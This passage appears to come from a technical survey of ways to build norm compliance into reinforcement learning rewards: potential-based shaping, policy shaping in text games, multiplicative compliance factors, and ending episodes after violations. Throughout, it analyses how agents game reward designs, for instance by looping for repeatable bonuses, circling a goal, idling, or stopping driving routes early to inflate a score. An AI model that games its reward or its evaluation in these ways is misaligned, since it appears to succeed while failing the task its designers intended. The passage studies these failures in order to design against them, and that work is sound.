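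Shaping can fail to speed up learning even when the potential Φ is a perfect guess of each state's value. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with Φ set to each state's true value under the best policy. Every best move then earned a shaped reward of 0, and every other move earned less. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. When Q-values start at 1, every move turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the agent has to try them all. When they start at −1, a poor move can look better than the untried alternatives, so the agent keeps repeating it. To fix this, the researchers add a suitable constant to the potential of every non-terminal state.

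### Bonuses that pay again and again

If a bonus is outside the theorem's class, the agent may also find a way to earn it repeatedly. Suppose a norm requires the delivery robot to give way to pedestrians at a crossing, and the designer adds a reward of 5 each time it does. The robot moves from the street (A) to the crossing (B), where it gives way, and on to the far pavement (C). From there it can deliver the parcel for a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or return to A by a footbridge. Every other move has a reward of −1.

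| Move | Task reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +5 | +4.95 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C to door | +10 | 0 | 0 |

Let γ = 0.99. With the plain bonus, delivering at the first opportunity is worth 4 − 0.99 + 9.80, or about 12.8. One trip round the loop takes three steps and is worth 4 − 0.99 − 0.98 = 2.03, so going round forever is worth 2.03 / (1 − 0.99³), or about 68. The robot therefore keeps giving way to pedestrians and never delivers the parcel. This result depends on how heavily the robot discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth only about 8.5 and delivery 11.2, so the robot delivers.

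The last column replaces the plain bonus with a potential of 5 at the crossing and 0 elsewhere. The robot gains 4.95 when it arrives and loses 5 when it leaves, and these cancel after discounting. Going round forever now gives a total reward of −100, while delivering gives 7.8. This removes the incentive to loop, but also the reward for giving way. As with the merchant that loitered for its bonus, penalising the robot each time it fails to give way would avoid both problems.

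The best-known case comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first reward function rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and not penalised on the rest. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar hypothetical case, in which a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

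### Policy shaping

A designer can also leave the reward alone and intervene when the agent chooses its action. Policy shaping makes the agent less likely to choose actions that the compliance judge flags as wrong. One version subtracts a fixed amount k from the Q-value of each flagged action just before the choice:

Q′(x, a) = Q(x, a) − k if the judge flags a, and Q′(x, a) = Q(x, a) otherwise

How much this lowers the chance of a flagged action depends on the agent's selection rule. If it chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, k = 10 divides the odds of a flagged action by about 22,000. If it always takes the action with the highest adjusted value, k has to exceed the flagged action's lead. The delivery robot would still choose the courtyard with k = 10, since 24 − 10 is 14 and the road is worth 10. With any k above 14, it takes the road. (As k grows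 without limit, policy shaping turns into a shield.)

For a single decision, this is the same arithmetic as a penalty, but the two can differ when a violation lies several steps ahead. Suppose the robot can take the road for 10 or enter an alley. At the end of the alley, it can cross the lawn for 14, which is a violation, or turn back and earn nothing. With no discounting and a penalty of 20, crossing is worth −6, so entering the alley is worth 0 and the robot learns to take the road. If the robot instead uses policy shaping at k = 20 and learns its Q-values from the task reward by ordinary Q-learning, entering the alley keeps a Q-value of 14, because the update assumes that the robot will take the highest-valued next action. The robot enters the alley, where crossing has an adjusted value of −6, so it turns back and earns nothing instead of the 10 it could have earned on the road.

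Policy shaping has an advantage during training because a judge that already recognises violations can discourage them from the first step, before the agent has incurred any penalties.

### Jiminy Cricket

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) compared policy shaping with a penalty in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. The player types commands such as "open door" and earns points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months marking morally significant events in more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rating their severity from 1 to 3. Murder scored 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

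The basic agent, CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and Q-learning to choose among them. For policy shaping, the researchers set k at 10 and used another language model, RoBERTa, as the judge, after training it on everyday moral judgements. For the penalty, they subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action. They also tested both methods with a perfect judge, which read the annotations directly. Each agent started from five different points in every game. The immorality score is the total severity of an agent's harmful actions towards others in an episode of at most 100 actions.

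| Method | Judge | Immorality | Share of available points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty | RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping | RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty | Perfect | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping | Perfect | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With RoBERTa as judge, policy shaping cut immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, although two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction. The agent also behaved better throughout training.

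The quality of the judge mattered more than the choice of method. Policy shaping did only slightly better than the penalty with RoBERTa, but much better with the perfect judge. RoBERTa scored 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and its only input was the command, in the form "I open door." From "I take lamp," it could not distinguish picking up the player's own lamp from stealing someone else's. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty has an advantage here, because it can take an action's consequences into account.

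The researchers' main method flagged an action only if RoBERTa's immorality score for it passed a threshold. When they instead subtracted an amount proportional to the score, immorality rose to 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%. They attribute both changes to noise in the scores.

The experiment is weaker evidence against penalties in general. A deduction of 10 at the moment of choice came close to a ban, but with a penalty of 0.5, any immoral action that gained a whole point was still worth taking. A larger penalty might have closed much of the gap. The agents also earned less than 4% of the available points, so they rarely reached situations in which progress required immoral actions. The expert walkthroughs included few unnecessary immoral actions but still had an average immorality score of 14.12, so an agent that never acted immorally might be unable to finish some of these games.

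### Later text-game experiments

Nahian and colleagues also compared policy shaping with multipliers, in smaller text worlds. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues returned to the Jiminy Cricket games in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), with an agent that used a language model to restrict the commands it considered. They reported 25% fewer harmful actions than earlier alignment methods and 4% better task performance.

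Pan, Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of misconduct in *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), which introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. Players pick from listed options instead of typing commands. Language models labelled the scenes for ethical violations, power-seeking and harm to others' wellbeing. Agents that learned to maximise the games' rewards behaved worse on these measures than agents that chose at random. The researchers applied policy shaping to the reinforcement learning agents and gave moral instructions to agents built on language models. Both changes reduced harmful behaviour, but the better-behaved agents generally earned less reward.

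## Multiplying the task reward by a compliance factor

A penalty takes a fixed amount from the agent, however much the agent is earning. A multiplier takes a share instead. The designer multiplies the task reward by the compliance score s (or, if the judge counts violations, by the violation factor m once for each violation):

R′(x, a) = s(x, a) · R(x, a)

The agent loses (1 − s)R when it violates the norm, so the penalty grows with the task reward. With s = 0.5, it loses 5 on a delivery worth 10 and 500 on one worth 1,000. This is useful if the temptation to break the norm also grows with the size of the job. It makes less sense if the harm is always the same. A robot that flattens a flower bed does as much damage carrying a letter as carrying a diamond, but a multiplier would penalize it very little if it was carrying the letter.

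### Ratios instead of differences

Suppose a compliant policy earns G₀, another policy earns G₁ but commits C violations, and both amounts are positive. If the multiplier applies to the total, the agent prefers the second policy when m^C · G₁ > G₀, which rearranges to

G₁ / G₀ > (1/m)^C

Under a penalty, the agent compares the extra reward per violation with λ, whereas under a multiplier, only the ratio of the task reward with violations to the task reward without them matters. With m = 0.5, one violation is worthwhile only if it more than doubles the task reward, and three violations are worthwhile only if they multiply it by more than eight. Gaining an extra 4 from one violation is therefore worthwhile for a robot that would otherwise earn 3, but not for one that would otherwise earn 10.

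Each further violation also reduces the reward by less than the one before. If the robot is due to earn 24, its first violation takes away 12, its second 6 and its third 3. After several violations it has little left to lose, whereas a penalty subtracts as much for the tenth violation as for the first.

### The delivery robot under a multiplier

The robot's four plans are now worth 0 (stay home), 10 (road), 14m (lawn) and 24m³ (courtyard).

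| m | Stay home | Road | Lawn | Courtyard | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 24 | Courtyard |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 11.2 | 12.29 | Courtyard |
| 0.74 | 0 | 10 | 10.36 | 9.73 | Lawn |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Road |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Road |

At m = 0.74 the robot crosses the lawn, which no penalty weight could make it do. The lawn scores higher than the road when 14m > 10, so m must be above 0.714, and higher than the courtyard when 14m > 24m³, so m must be below 0.764. Between these two values, the robot commits exactly one violation a day.

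Logarithms show why this works. For positive earnings,

log(m^C · G) = log G − C · log(1/m)

Multiplying the earnings by m for each violation is therefore equivalent to subtracting log(1/m) per violation from the logarithm of the earnings. On the earlier graph of violations against earnings, the lawn was just below the line from the road to the courtyard. With the logarithm of earnings on the vertical axis, the line at one violation corresponds to earnings of 13.39, so the lawn, at 14, is above it.

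In a single choice with certain outcomes, a multiplier can select any plan with a positive reward that a penalty can select. If a plan with reward R is best under a penalty λ, it is also best under m = e^(−λ/R). For example, a penalty of 5 makes the robot choose the road, and so does m = e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The reverse doesn't hold, because some multipliers select the lawn and no penalty does. But if the lawn's reward were 12, no value of m would make the robot choose it.

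A designer who wants one violation a day has to set m within a narrow range, and needs to know what each plan earns to find that range. If the lawn is off limits, any m below 0.714 is enough to keep the agent off it. As with λ, choosing a safe value requires a rough idea of how much violations can raise earnings, but the designer estimates a ratio rather than an amount.

Multipliers and penalties differ more when the robot has no compliant way to do its job. Suppose the road is closed. With m = 0.5, staying home is worth 0, the lawn 7 and the courtyard 3, so the robot crosses the lawn. No m above zero would keep it at home, because a fraction of a positive reward is still positive. A multiplier can't reduce the value of a violation below zero, so even at m = 0 the three remaining plans tie. A penalty above 14 would keep the robot at home, because it would make both routes worth less than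 staying there.

This limit helps when accidents are possible. If the robot has a 2% chance of clipping a lawn whenever it takes the road, a penalty above 500 makes it stay at home. With a multiplier, the expected reward for taking the road is 9.9 at m = 0.5 and 9.8 at m = 0, so the robot keeps working.

### Changing the scale or the zero point

If the company pays ten times as much for every delivery, the plans at m = 0.5 are worth 0, 100, 70 and 30, and the robot stays on the road. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule that multiplying every reward by a positive constant k multiplies the best policy's Q-values by k. The ranking of actions therefore stays the same. The designer can keep the same m when earnings are recorded in another currency, but can't keep the same λ.

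Adding or subtracting a constant is harmless under a penalty but can cause serious problems under a multiplier. Suppose the company deducts a daily running cost of 20 from every plan before applying m = 0.5.

| Plan | Reward after the deduction | Violations | Reward after multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Road | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Lawn | −6 | 1 | −3 |
| Courtyard | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

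The robot moves from the road to the courtyard, although the plans' task rewards differ by as much as before. The lawn also overtakes the road, because its loss is halved from 6 to 3. When the task reward is negative, shrinking it rewards the violation. With a deduction of 30, even the courtyard has a loss of 6, but its three violations shrink this to 0.75, and it is still the best plan.

Adding a constant to the task reward makes the multiplier stricter. With a daily bonus of 100 for every plan and m = 0.74, the road is worth 110 and the lawn 84.4. The robot goes back to the road because crossing the lawn now reduces the bonus as well as the delivery reward.

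Negative rewards are common in reinforcement learning. Designers often subtract 1 for every step so that the agent hurries. If the multiplier also applies to that cost, a robot driving along the grass pays only 0.5 per step and has a reason to stay there. A simple remedy is to multiply only positive rewards and leave costs alone:

R′ = s · max(R, 0) + min(R, 0)

A violation then never makes a loss smaller, although it also costs nothing in a step where the agent makes a loss.

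*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a related safeguard in a driving simulation. A collision removes half of the reward the car has accumulated so far, up to a maximum of 20. This amounts to a fixed penalty of 20 for a car that has accumulated more than 40, and no penalty for a car whose accumulated reward is zero or negative.

### Multiplying each step or the whole episode

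The robot makes one decision a day in the running example, so it makes no difference whether the designer multiplies each step's reward or the day's total. In longer tasks the two forms can teach opposite behaviour. Without discounting, they are:

- Each step: G′ = s₀R₀ + s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + …
- Whole episode: G′ = (s₀ · s₁ · s₂ · …) × (R₀ + R₁ + R₂ + …)

Suppose the robot now drives step by step and receives its pay only when it reaches the door. It commits all its violations on the way, in steps where the task reward is zero. With m = 0.5, the plans have these values:

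| Plan | Violations on the way | Pay at the door | Multiplying each step | Multiplying the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawn | 1 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Courtyard | 3 | 24 | 24 | 3 |

The per-step multiplier has no effect because the task reward it multiplies is already zero, so the robot goes through the courtyard even if m is 0. More generally, a per-step multiplier gives an agent an incentive to commit its violations in steps with little task reward.

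Multiplying the total closes this gap but makes learning harder. The value of a delivery now depends on earlier violations, so the state has to include a count of them. If the designer gives the multiplied total only at the end of the episode, the agent also has to work out which of its actions reduced it.

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses the per-step form to train simulated cars. The car's reward at each step is the percentage of the route it covers in that step, multiplied by a factor for each minor rule it is breaking, such as the speed limit. Serious infractions such as collisions end the episode instead. A stationary car covers no distance and earns no reward, so a factor that applied only at that moment could not discourage it from misbehaving. *CaRL* therefore allows a factor to apply for several steps, so that it reduces the car's reward once it moves again. In principle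 the car could wait until the factor expires, but discounting reduces the value of reward earned later.

They met the same problem in nuPlan, a second simulator, where every run lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. Once the car finished its route, it would have no more reward to lose, and so no incentive to drive safely. They added a constant bonus for every step, so the car still has reward to lose until the run ends.

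Multiplying progress by compliance also prevents some exploits, because an agent that makes no progress gets no reward. Under a sum, an agent can collect rewards for good conduct without doing its job, like the merchant that loitered in the dangerous area. Jaeger and colleagues found an example in Roach, an older driving reward that adds separate terms for speed, position and so on. A car standing at a red light received the full reward for correct speed. Early in training, some cars learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red, and trained cars still slowed down as they approached a green light.

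### Why multiplying the total can reward stopping early

CARLA, the simulator in which Jaeger and colleagues did most of their work, has a public leaderboard for self-driving programs. Its driving score is a prominent example of multiplying the total. A route's score is the percentage completed, multiplied by a factor for every infraction (*SimLingo*, 2025). *LangProp* (2024) lists the factors: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs two red lights scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29.

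Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that on long routes a car can raise this score by giving up early. Suppose that, on average, a car's infractions multiply its score by I for every kilometre. If the route is L kilometres long and the car completes a fraction x of it, its expected score is roughly

100 · x · I^(xL)

For their own program, the researchers estimated that I was 0.43. Driving a second kilometre doubles the distance but multiplies the score by 0.43, and 2 × 0.43 is only 0.86, so the second kilometre lowers the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point:

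x = −1 / (L · ln I)

With L = 10.3 km, x is 0.115, so the car should stop after about 1.2 km. By the formula, it would then score about 4.2, compared with 0.02 for finishing the route. Finishing a route of this length would be the best option only if I were above 0.907, which means very few infractions.

Zimmerlin and colleagues tested this by making their car stop after 1.5 km. Its average route completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. The strongest leaderboard entries completed at most about 18% of their routes, so the researchers infer that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not.

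In this case the score ranked finished programs and wasn't used to train them, so the people who built the programs responded to the incentive. An agent trained to maximise the same score would have the same incentive. The per-step form avoids this incentive because a new violation doesn't reduce the reward the agent has already earned.

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying the completed percentage by I, the infraction factor per kilometre, instead of by the product of all infraction factors. The score then rises in proportion to distance. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopted this version for long routes. The leaderboard's organisers later changed their formula to encourage route completion, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

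### A product as a logical AND

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) made an early argument for multiplying rewards. They wanted a controller that would make a small racing drone follow the pilot's commands without jerking the motors. Their group's earlier system, Neuroflight, added together five reward terms with coefficients ranging from 1 to a billion. Only one of the dozens of controllers it produced could fly the real drone.

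Mysore and colleagues argued that adding rewards is the wrong way to combine goals that all matter, because an agent can neglect one goal and make up for it on another. They wanted an operation that works like a logical AND, which is true only if all its parts are true. Multiplication works this way for scores between 0 and 1. If an agent scores 0.9 on two goals and 0 on a third, the average is 0.6, but the product is 0.

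They made two changes to the plain product. For K scores r₁ to r_K, the combined reward is

r = (min(1, r₁ + ε) × … × min(1, r_K + ε))^(1/K)

The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean. Without it, the reward would shrink as the designer added goals: ten scores of 0.9 have a product of about 0.35, but their geometric mean is 0.9. The small number ε keeps every factor above zero. If one factor were exactly zero, the reward would be zero however well the agent did on everything else, and it could not learn from improvements there. With ε = 0.01, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give about 0.2. (*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains language models to reason, also keeps its factors above zero so that one bad category cannot wipe out the reward.)

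Multiplication works exactly like AND only when every score is 0 or 1. When scores fall between these values, the agent can still trade one goal against another. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36, slightly better than the 0.35 from scores of 0.5 and 0.7. The delivery robot makes the same kind of trade when it crosses the lawn at m = 0.74. Mysore and colleagues go too far when they write that an agent cannot offset poor performance on one goal by doing better on another. It can still do so as the neglected score approaches zero, but it needs a larger improvement on the other goal to make up for each further drop.

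They also noted that the product is unaffected by scale but "sensitive to translation", and suggested using this sensitivity to make some goals count for more. For example, adding 1 to a score that runs from 0 to 1 makes it run from 1 to 2, so the worst performance on that goal halves the reward instead of reducing it to zero.

For the drone, the scores measured how closely it followed commands, how smoothly its motors changed speed and how close motor use stayed to the level needed for hovering. Every controller trained this way could fly the real drone. On average, the new controllers followed commands with an error of 4.2 degrees per second and drew 5.9 amps, compared with 5.2 degrees per second and 22.9 amps for the best Neuroflight controller. Training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

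These improvements do not show that multiplication is better, because the researchers had also changed what information the controller received and which manoeuvres it practised. They ran a better-controlled test on four standard simulated tasks: making a two-legged "half cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" run, and balancing two kinds of pendulum. For each task, they trained agents with three learning algorithms, using either the sum or the product of the rewards, and scored every agent on both measures.

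In 19 of the 24 comparisons, the agents trained on the product varied less from one training run to the next. As one might expect, they did better in 9 of 12 cases when the researchers scored them by the product. They also did better in 6 of 12 cases when scored by the sum, even though the other agents had trained on it.

The behaviour of the agents trained on the sum fits the argument about neglected goals. Some of the half cheetahs ran faster by pushing their joints to their limits and using more energy. Some agents kept a pendulum upright but ignored the goals of moving slowly and using little force. The product failed most clearly with the ant. Under one of the algorithms, the ant trained on the product scored −138 on the sum, while the ant trained on the sum scored 1,300. That algorithm also failed when the researchers gave it only the rescaled reward for progress, so they attributed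 the failure to the rescaling rather than the multiplication.

Only the acrobot task, which uses a pendulum with two joints, had identical component scores for the sum and the product. On the other tasks, the sum had hand-tuned weights and the product had rescaled components, so the two rewards differed in more than how they combined the components. On the acrobot, agents trained with the product did better on both measures with all three algorithms. This is the paper's best evidence for multiplication, although it comes from a single task.

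*Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the group, reports a similar result for drones. The researchers combined an agent's estimated return with measures of smoothness, and compared six agents trained on the product of these terms with six trained on their sum. The product gave more consistent results and needed less tuning. However, the researchers used it in the objective that the learning algorithm maximised, rather than in the reward for each step.

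Jaeger and colleagues' driving experiments gave more mixed results. When the learning algorithm used small batches of 256 samples, cars trained on the summed Roach reward achieved a driving score of 34, and those trained on the multiplied reward achieved 21. With batches of 1,024, the summed reward gave 2 and the multiplied reward 38. At the larger size, cars trained on the sum often learned not to drive, which still earned them high rewards for position and orientation. Roach also uses hand-written rules to decide how fast and where the car should go, so the two rewards differ in more than whether they add or multiply.

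In nuPlan, adding the reward terms worked slightly better than multiplying them. The benchmark adds up scores for progress, comfort, speed and distance from other cars. When Jaeger and colleagues added these terms using the benchmark's weights, the car's score rose by about 2.5 points, to over 93 out of 100. They had also doubled the amount of training, so the change in reward may not account for all of the gain. They do not recommend this sum in general, because early experiments in CARLA again produced cars that avoided driving.

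### Multipliers in text games

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) multiplied the task reward by a factor for compliance with social norms. They measured compliance with a language model trained on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. Given a description of an action, the model returns L₊, its confidence that the action is normative, and L₋, its confidence that it is not.

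The researchers compared three ways of using these numbers with an agent that learned from the task reward alone:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by the positive score: R′ = R × L₊.
- GG-mix multiplies it by the difference: R′ = R × (L₊ − L₋).
- GG-shaped is a form of policy shaping that multiplies the agent's preference for each action by L₊ − L₋.

The multipliers use the classifier's raw outputs, L₊ and L₋, which can be any positive or negative number rather than only scores between 0 and 1. In GG-mix, a negative multiplier usefully turns the reward for a bad action into a punishment. But if the task reward is already negative, the product is positive and the agent gains from behaving badly. For example, a task reward of −1 and a multiplier of −2 give +2. GG-pos can also turn a positive task reward into a punishment when L₊ is negative, even if L₋ is lower still and the classifier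 therefore labels the action normative.

GG-shaped has the same weakness, because an agent's raw preference for an action can also be negative. An action with a preference of −3 and a multiplier of −2 ends up at +6, so the agent becomes more likely to choose an action that both it and the judge rated poorly. Subtracting a fixed amount from flagged actions, as in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, avoids this problem.

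Al Nahian and colleagues tested the agents in three small text worlds. In Playground World, a child has to put on sports gear, attend a team meeting and go out to play, and can help or annoy teammates while doing so. In Superhero World, the hero has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. The hero can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or take a longer route by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns rewards for stamping forms. Each time the clerk helps a customer or colleague, a randomly chosen form no longer earns a reward.

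The multipliers did best in Superhero World. The agent without norms preferred the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix took the peaceful one almost every time. GG-shaped preferred the peaceful route less consistently. Both routes lead to the same task reward, so the multiplier has a reward to scale on either one.

The judge's moral judgements may not explain this success. Averaged over the different wordings in the experiment, its normalised scores slightly favoured shooting the robbers over persuading them to surrender, although they favoured questioning the informant over beating him. The wording also mattered, since with one of three sets of descriptions GG-mix chose a mixture of violent and peaceful actions.

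In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix almost never helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the reward for normative behaviour was too small to make up for the reward lost on forms. But the formulas imply that helping a customer earns nothing at all, because its task reward is zero and zero multiplied by any score is zero. Even with a perfect judge or a larger multiplier, a clerk who helps would only lose the reward for a form.

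By the same reasoning, helping teammates in Playground World should earn nothing, yet around 40% of GG-pos's actions there counted as normative. Optional actions did not reduce the task reward in that world, so the agent had little reason to avoid them. The researchers also counted any action as normative if it was not needed for the shortest solution and did not cause the quest to fail. The 40% is therefore weak evidence that the multiplier taught the agent to be helpful.

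GG-shaped did help people in Clerk World, because it changes how the agent chooses and can favour an action that earns no task reward. However, the agent's task score was only about 40% of the highest the researchers observed. Multiplying the task reward can only influence how the agent does things that already earn reward, so a designer who wants it to perform other duties could also add a separate reward for them, or a penalty for neglecting them.

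## Ending the episode after a violation

A multiplier on each step's reward cannot discourage a violation in a step that earns nothing. One remedy is to let the violation scale down everything the agent would earn afterwards. The simplest version ends the episode at the first violation, which multiplies all later rewards by zero. A milder version ends it with probability δ, which multiplies the expected later rewards by 1 − δ:

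G′ = R₀ + γ(1 − δ₀)R₁ + γ²(1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)R₂ + …

In a step without violations, δ is 0. The factors multiply, so two violations with δ = 0.5 leave the agent a quarter of its later reward. The simulation can keep running while the training program scales down the rewards it records.

### The lost future as a penalty

Let V be the return the agent can expect from the next step onwards if the episode continues. A violation costs it δγV. If complying and violating lead to the same next state, the agent violates when

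(reward now with the violation) − (reward now without it) > δγV

The right side replaces the penalty weight λ, but the designer doesn't have to choose it. It varies by state, because an agent loses more from ending the episode when it expects more future reward. It also scales with the task reward, so changing the reward's units, such as the currency in which earnings are recorded, has no effect.

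Suppose the delivery robot now works every day, and the company retires it after any day with a violation. The robot keeps that day's reward but receives none afterwards.

| γ | Road every day | Lawn once | Courtyard once | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 14 | 24 | Road |
| 0.6 | 25 | 14 | 24 | Road |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 24 | Courtyard |

The robot complies if γ is above 0.583. Designers usually choose γ to suit the task and the learning algorithm, but here it also determines how strongly ending the episode deters the agent.

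The robot is dismissed whether it commits one violation or three. If any violation is worth dismissal, the courtyard is the best one, so the robot never crosses the lawn.

Dismissal can deter the robot even if it isn't certain. At γ = 0.9, a robot that keeps to the road has future reward worth 90, and the courtyard earns 14 more than the road. A 25% chance of dismissal lowers the expected value of that future reward by 22.5, which is enough to deter the robot. A 10% chance lowers it by only 9, so the robot goes through the courtyard every day until the company dismisses it.

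### When dismissal is no threat

If the robot's contract ends on a known date, it has no future reward to lose on the last day, so it goes through the courtyard. With γ = 0.9, it still takes the road the day before, since 10 + 0.9 × 24 = 31.6 is more than 24. With γ = 0.5, it goes through the courtyard on its first day.

If an agent loses reward on each day it works, it does better by getting dismissed. A running cost of 20 a day reduces the reward for the road to −10 and for the courtyard to 4. At γ = 0.9, taking the road every day is worth −100, while a single trip through the courtyard earns 4 and ends the losses. *SoloParkour* (2024), a project on legged robots that cross obstacles, prevents this by adding a survival bonus of 0.5 at every step and raising any negative total to zero.

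A constant bonus strengthens the deterrent because ending the episode also ends the bonus. At γ = 0.5, a bonus of 5 a day makes the road worth 30 and one courtyard trip worth 29, so the robot complies. But if accidents are possible, a large bonus can make the robot idle. If γ is 0.9 and each road trip carries a 2% chance of clipping a lawn and being dismissed, taking the road is worth about 85 without a bonus, and staying at home is worth 0. Once the bonus exceeds about 56 a day, staying at home is worth more because it never puts the bonus at risk.

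### Early-terminated decision processes

A designer can also attach a final penalty to termination. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds an end state to the MDP. The agent enters it when its violations exceed the violation budget d, and from then on it receives a termination reward rₑ instead of the task reward. For deterministic tasks of fixed length, the paper proves that if rₑ is low enough, the best policy in the new MDP is also the best policy that respects the budget in the original. This is because a compliant policy earns the same in both MDPs, and a low enough rₑ makes every other policy worse than the best compliant one.

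For the robot on its last day, with no violations allowed, "low enough" means below −14. Like the smallest sufficient λ, this limit depends on the task reward.

The researchers tested the method in a maze where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Episodes lasted at most 32 steps. Each step at the goal gave a reward of 30 and every other step gave −0.1, so an agent that never found the goal would receive −3.2 over a full episode. If stepping into lava merely ended the episode, such an agent would do best to step in at once. The researchers removed this incentive by setting rₑ to −10.

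Early termination also limits what the agent can learn about, because an agent that explores at random soon hits the lava and rarely sees distant parts of the maze. Sun and colleagues therefore added a recurrent network, which summarises the agent's last few steps, to TD3, a standard learning algorithm. The combination succeeded 10 times out of 10 in an easy maze and 8 out of 10 in a hard one. Plain TD3 succeeded twice in each, and two established methods for constrained learning succeeded at most four times in the easy maze and once in the hard one.

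Ending the episode can also speed up learning. In three simulated walking tasks, agents learned to walk when a fall ended the episode but failed to learn when the episode continued, probably because they spent much of their training on the ground.

Some of the other tasks allowed a budget of violations, but the researchers still ended the episode at the first violation. In a driving task, this produced fewer violations and more reward than tracking the remaining budget. They acknowledge that this approach would fail if the agent had to commit a violation to finish the task, for instance by crossing a forbidden strip around its starting point.

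The argument for ending the episode after a violation is that an ideal policy never commits one, so the agent does not need to learn how to continue afterward. This fits badly with contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only once a norm has been violated. If the episode always ends when the robot touches the lawn, the robot never learns to drive slowly there.

### Constraints as Terminations

A learner that breaks some rule at almost every step gets little useful information from immediate termination. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", made the probability of termination depend on how serious the violation is. They trained a four-legged robot called Solo in simulation, with more than 60 constraint terms covering collisions, motor torques, joint speeds and walking style. For each constraint i, the algorithm measures the excess,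 the amount by which the robot exceeds the limit. It then computes

δ = the largest value, over all i, of pᵢ × min(1, excessᵢ / recent maximumᵢ)

The recent maximum is a running average of the largest excess in each batch of training data. The cap pᵢ is the highest termination probability that constraint i can cause. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, the robot applies 3.5, the recent maximum excess is 2 and the cap is 0.25. Then δ = 0.25 × 0.5 / 2, or about 0.06, and the algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later ones by 0.94.

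Collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces had a cap of 1. For the other constraints, the researchers raised the cap from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could first discover how to walk. They compared four methods on flat ground in simulation:

| Method | Task reward | Time with a torque violation |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, a penalty-based method | 593.2 | 8% |
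| All caps set to 1 | 0 | – |
| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |

The last two methods learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always violates something, so it never receives useful feedback. Their version of early termination changed only the formula for δ, so their experiment is not a full test of Sun and colleagues' method.

They then ran the trained policies on the real robot, which had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope and climb onto a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. The style rules applied only on flat ground. When the researchers enforced them everywhere, success fell to 34.4%, partly because a robot cannot keep its body level while climbing stairs.

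In another version, the researchers replaced the reward for following speed commands with a constraint that required the robot to follow them. Success rose to 90.6%, but torque violations also rose, to 1.7%. Success increased most on the sideways stairs, from 42.5% to 85%. The robot trained with the reward often would not climb them.

### Weak spots in the termination signal

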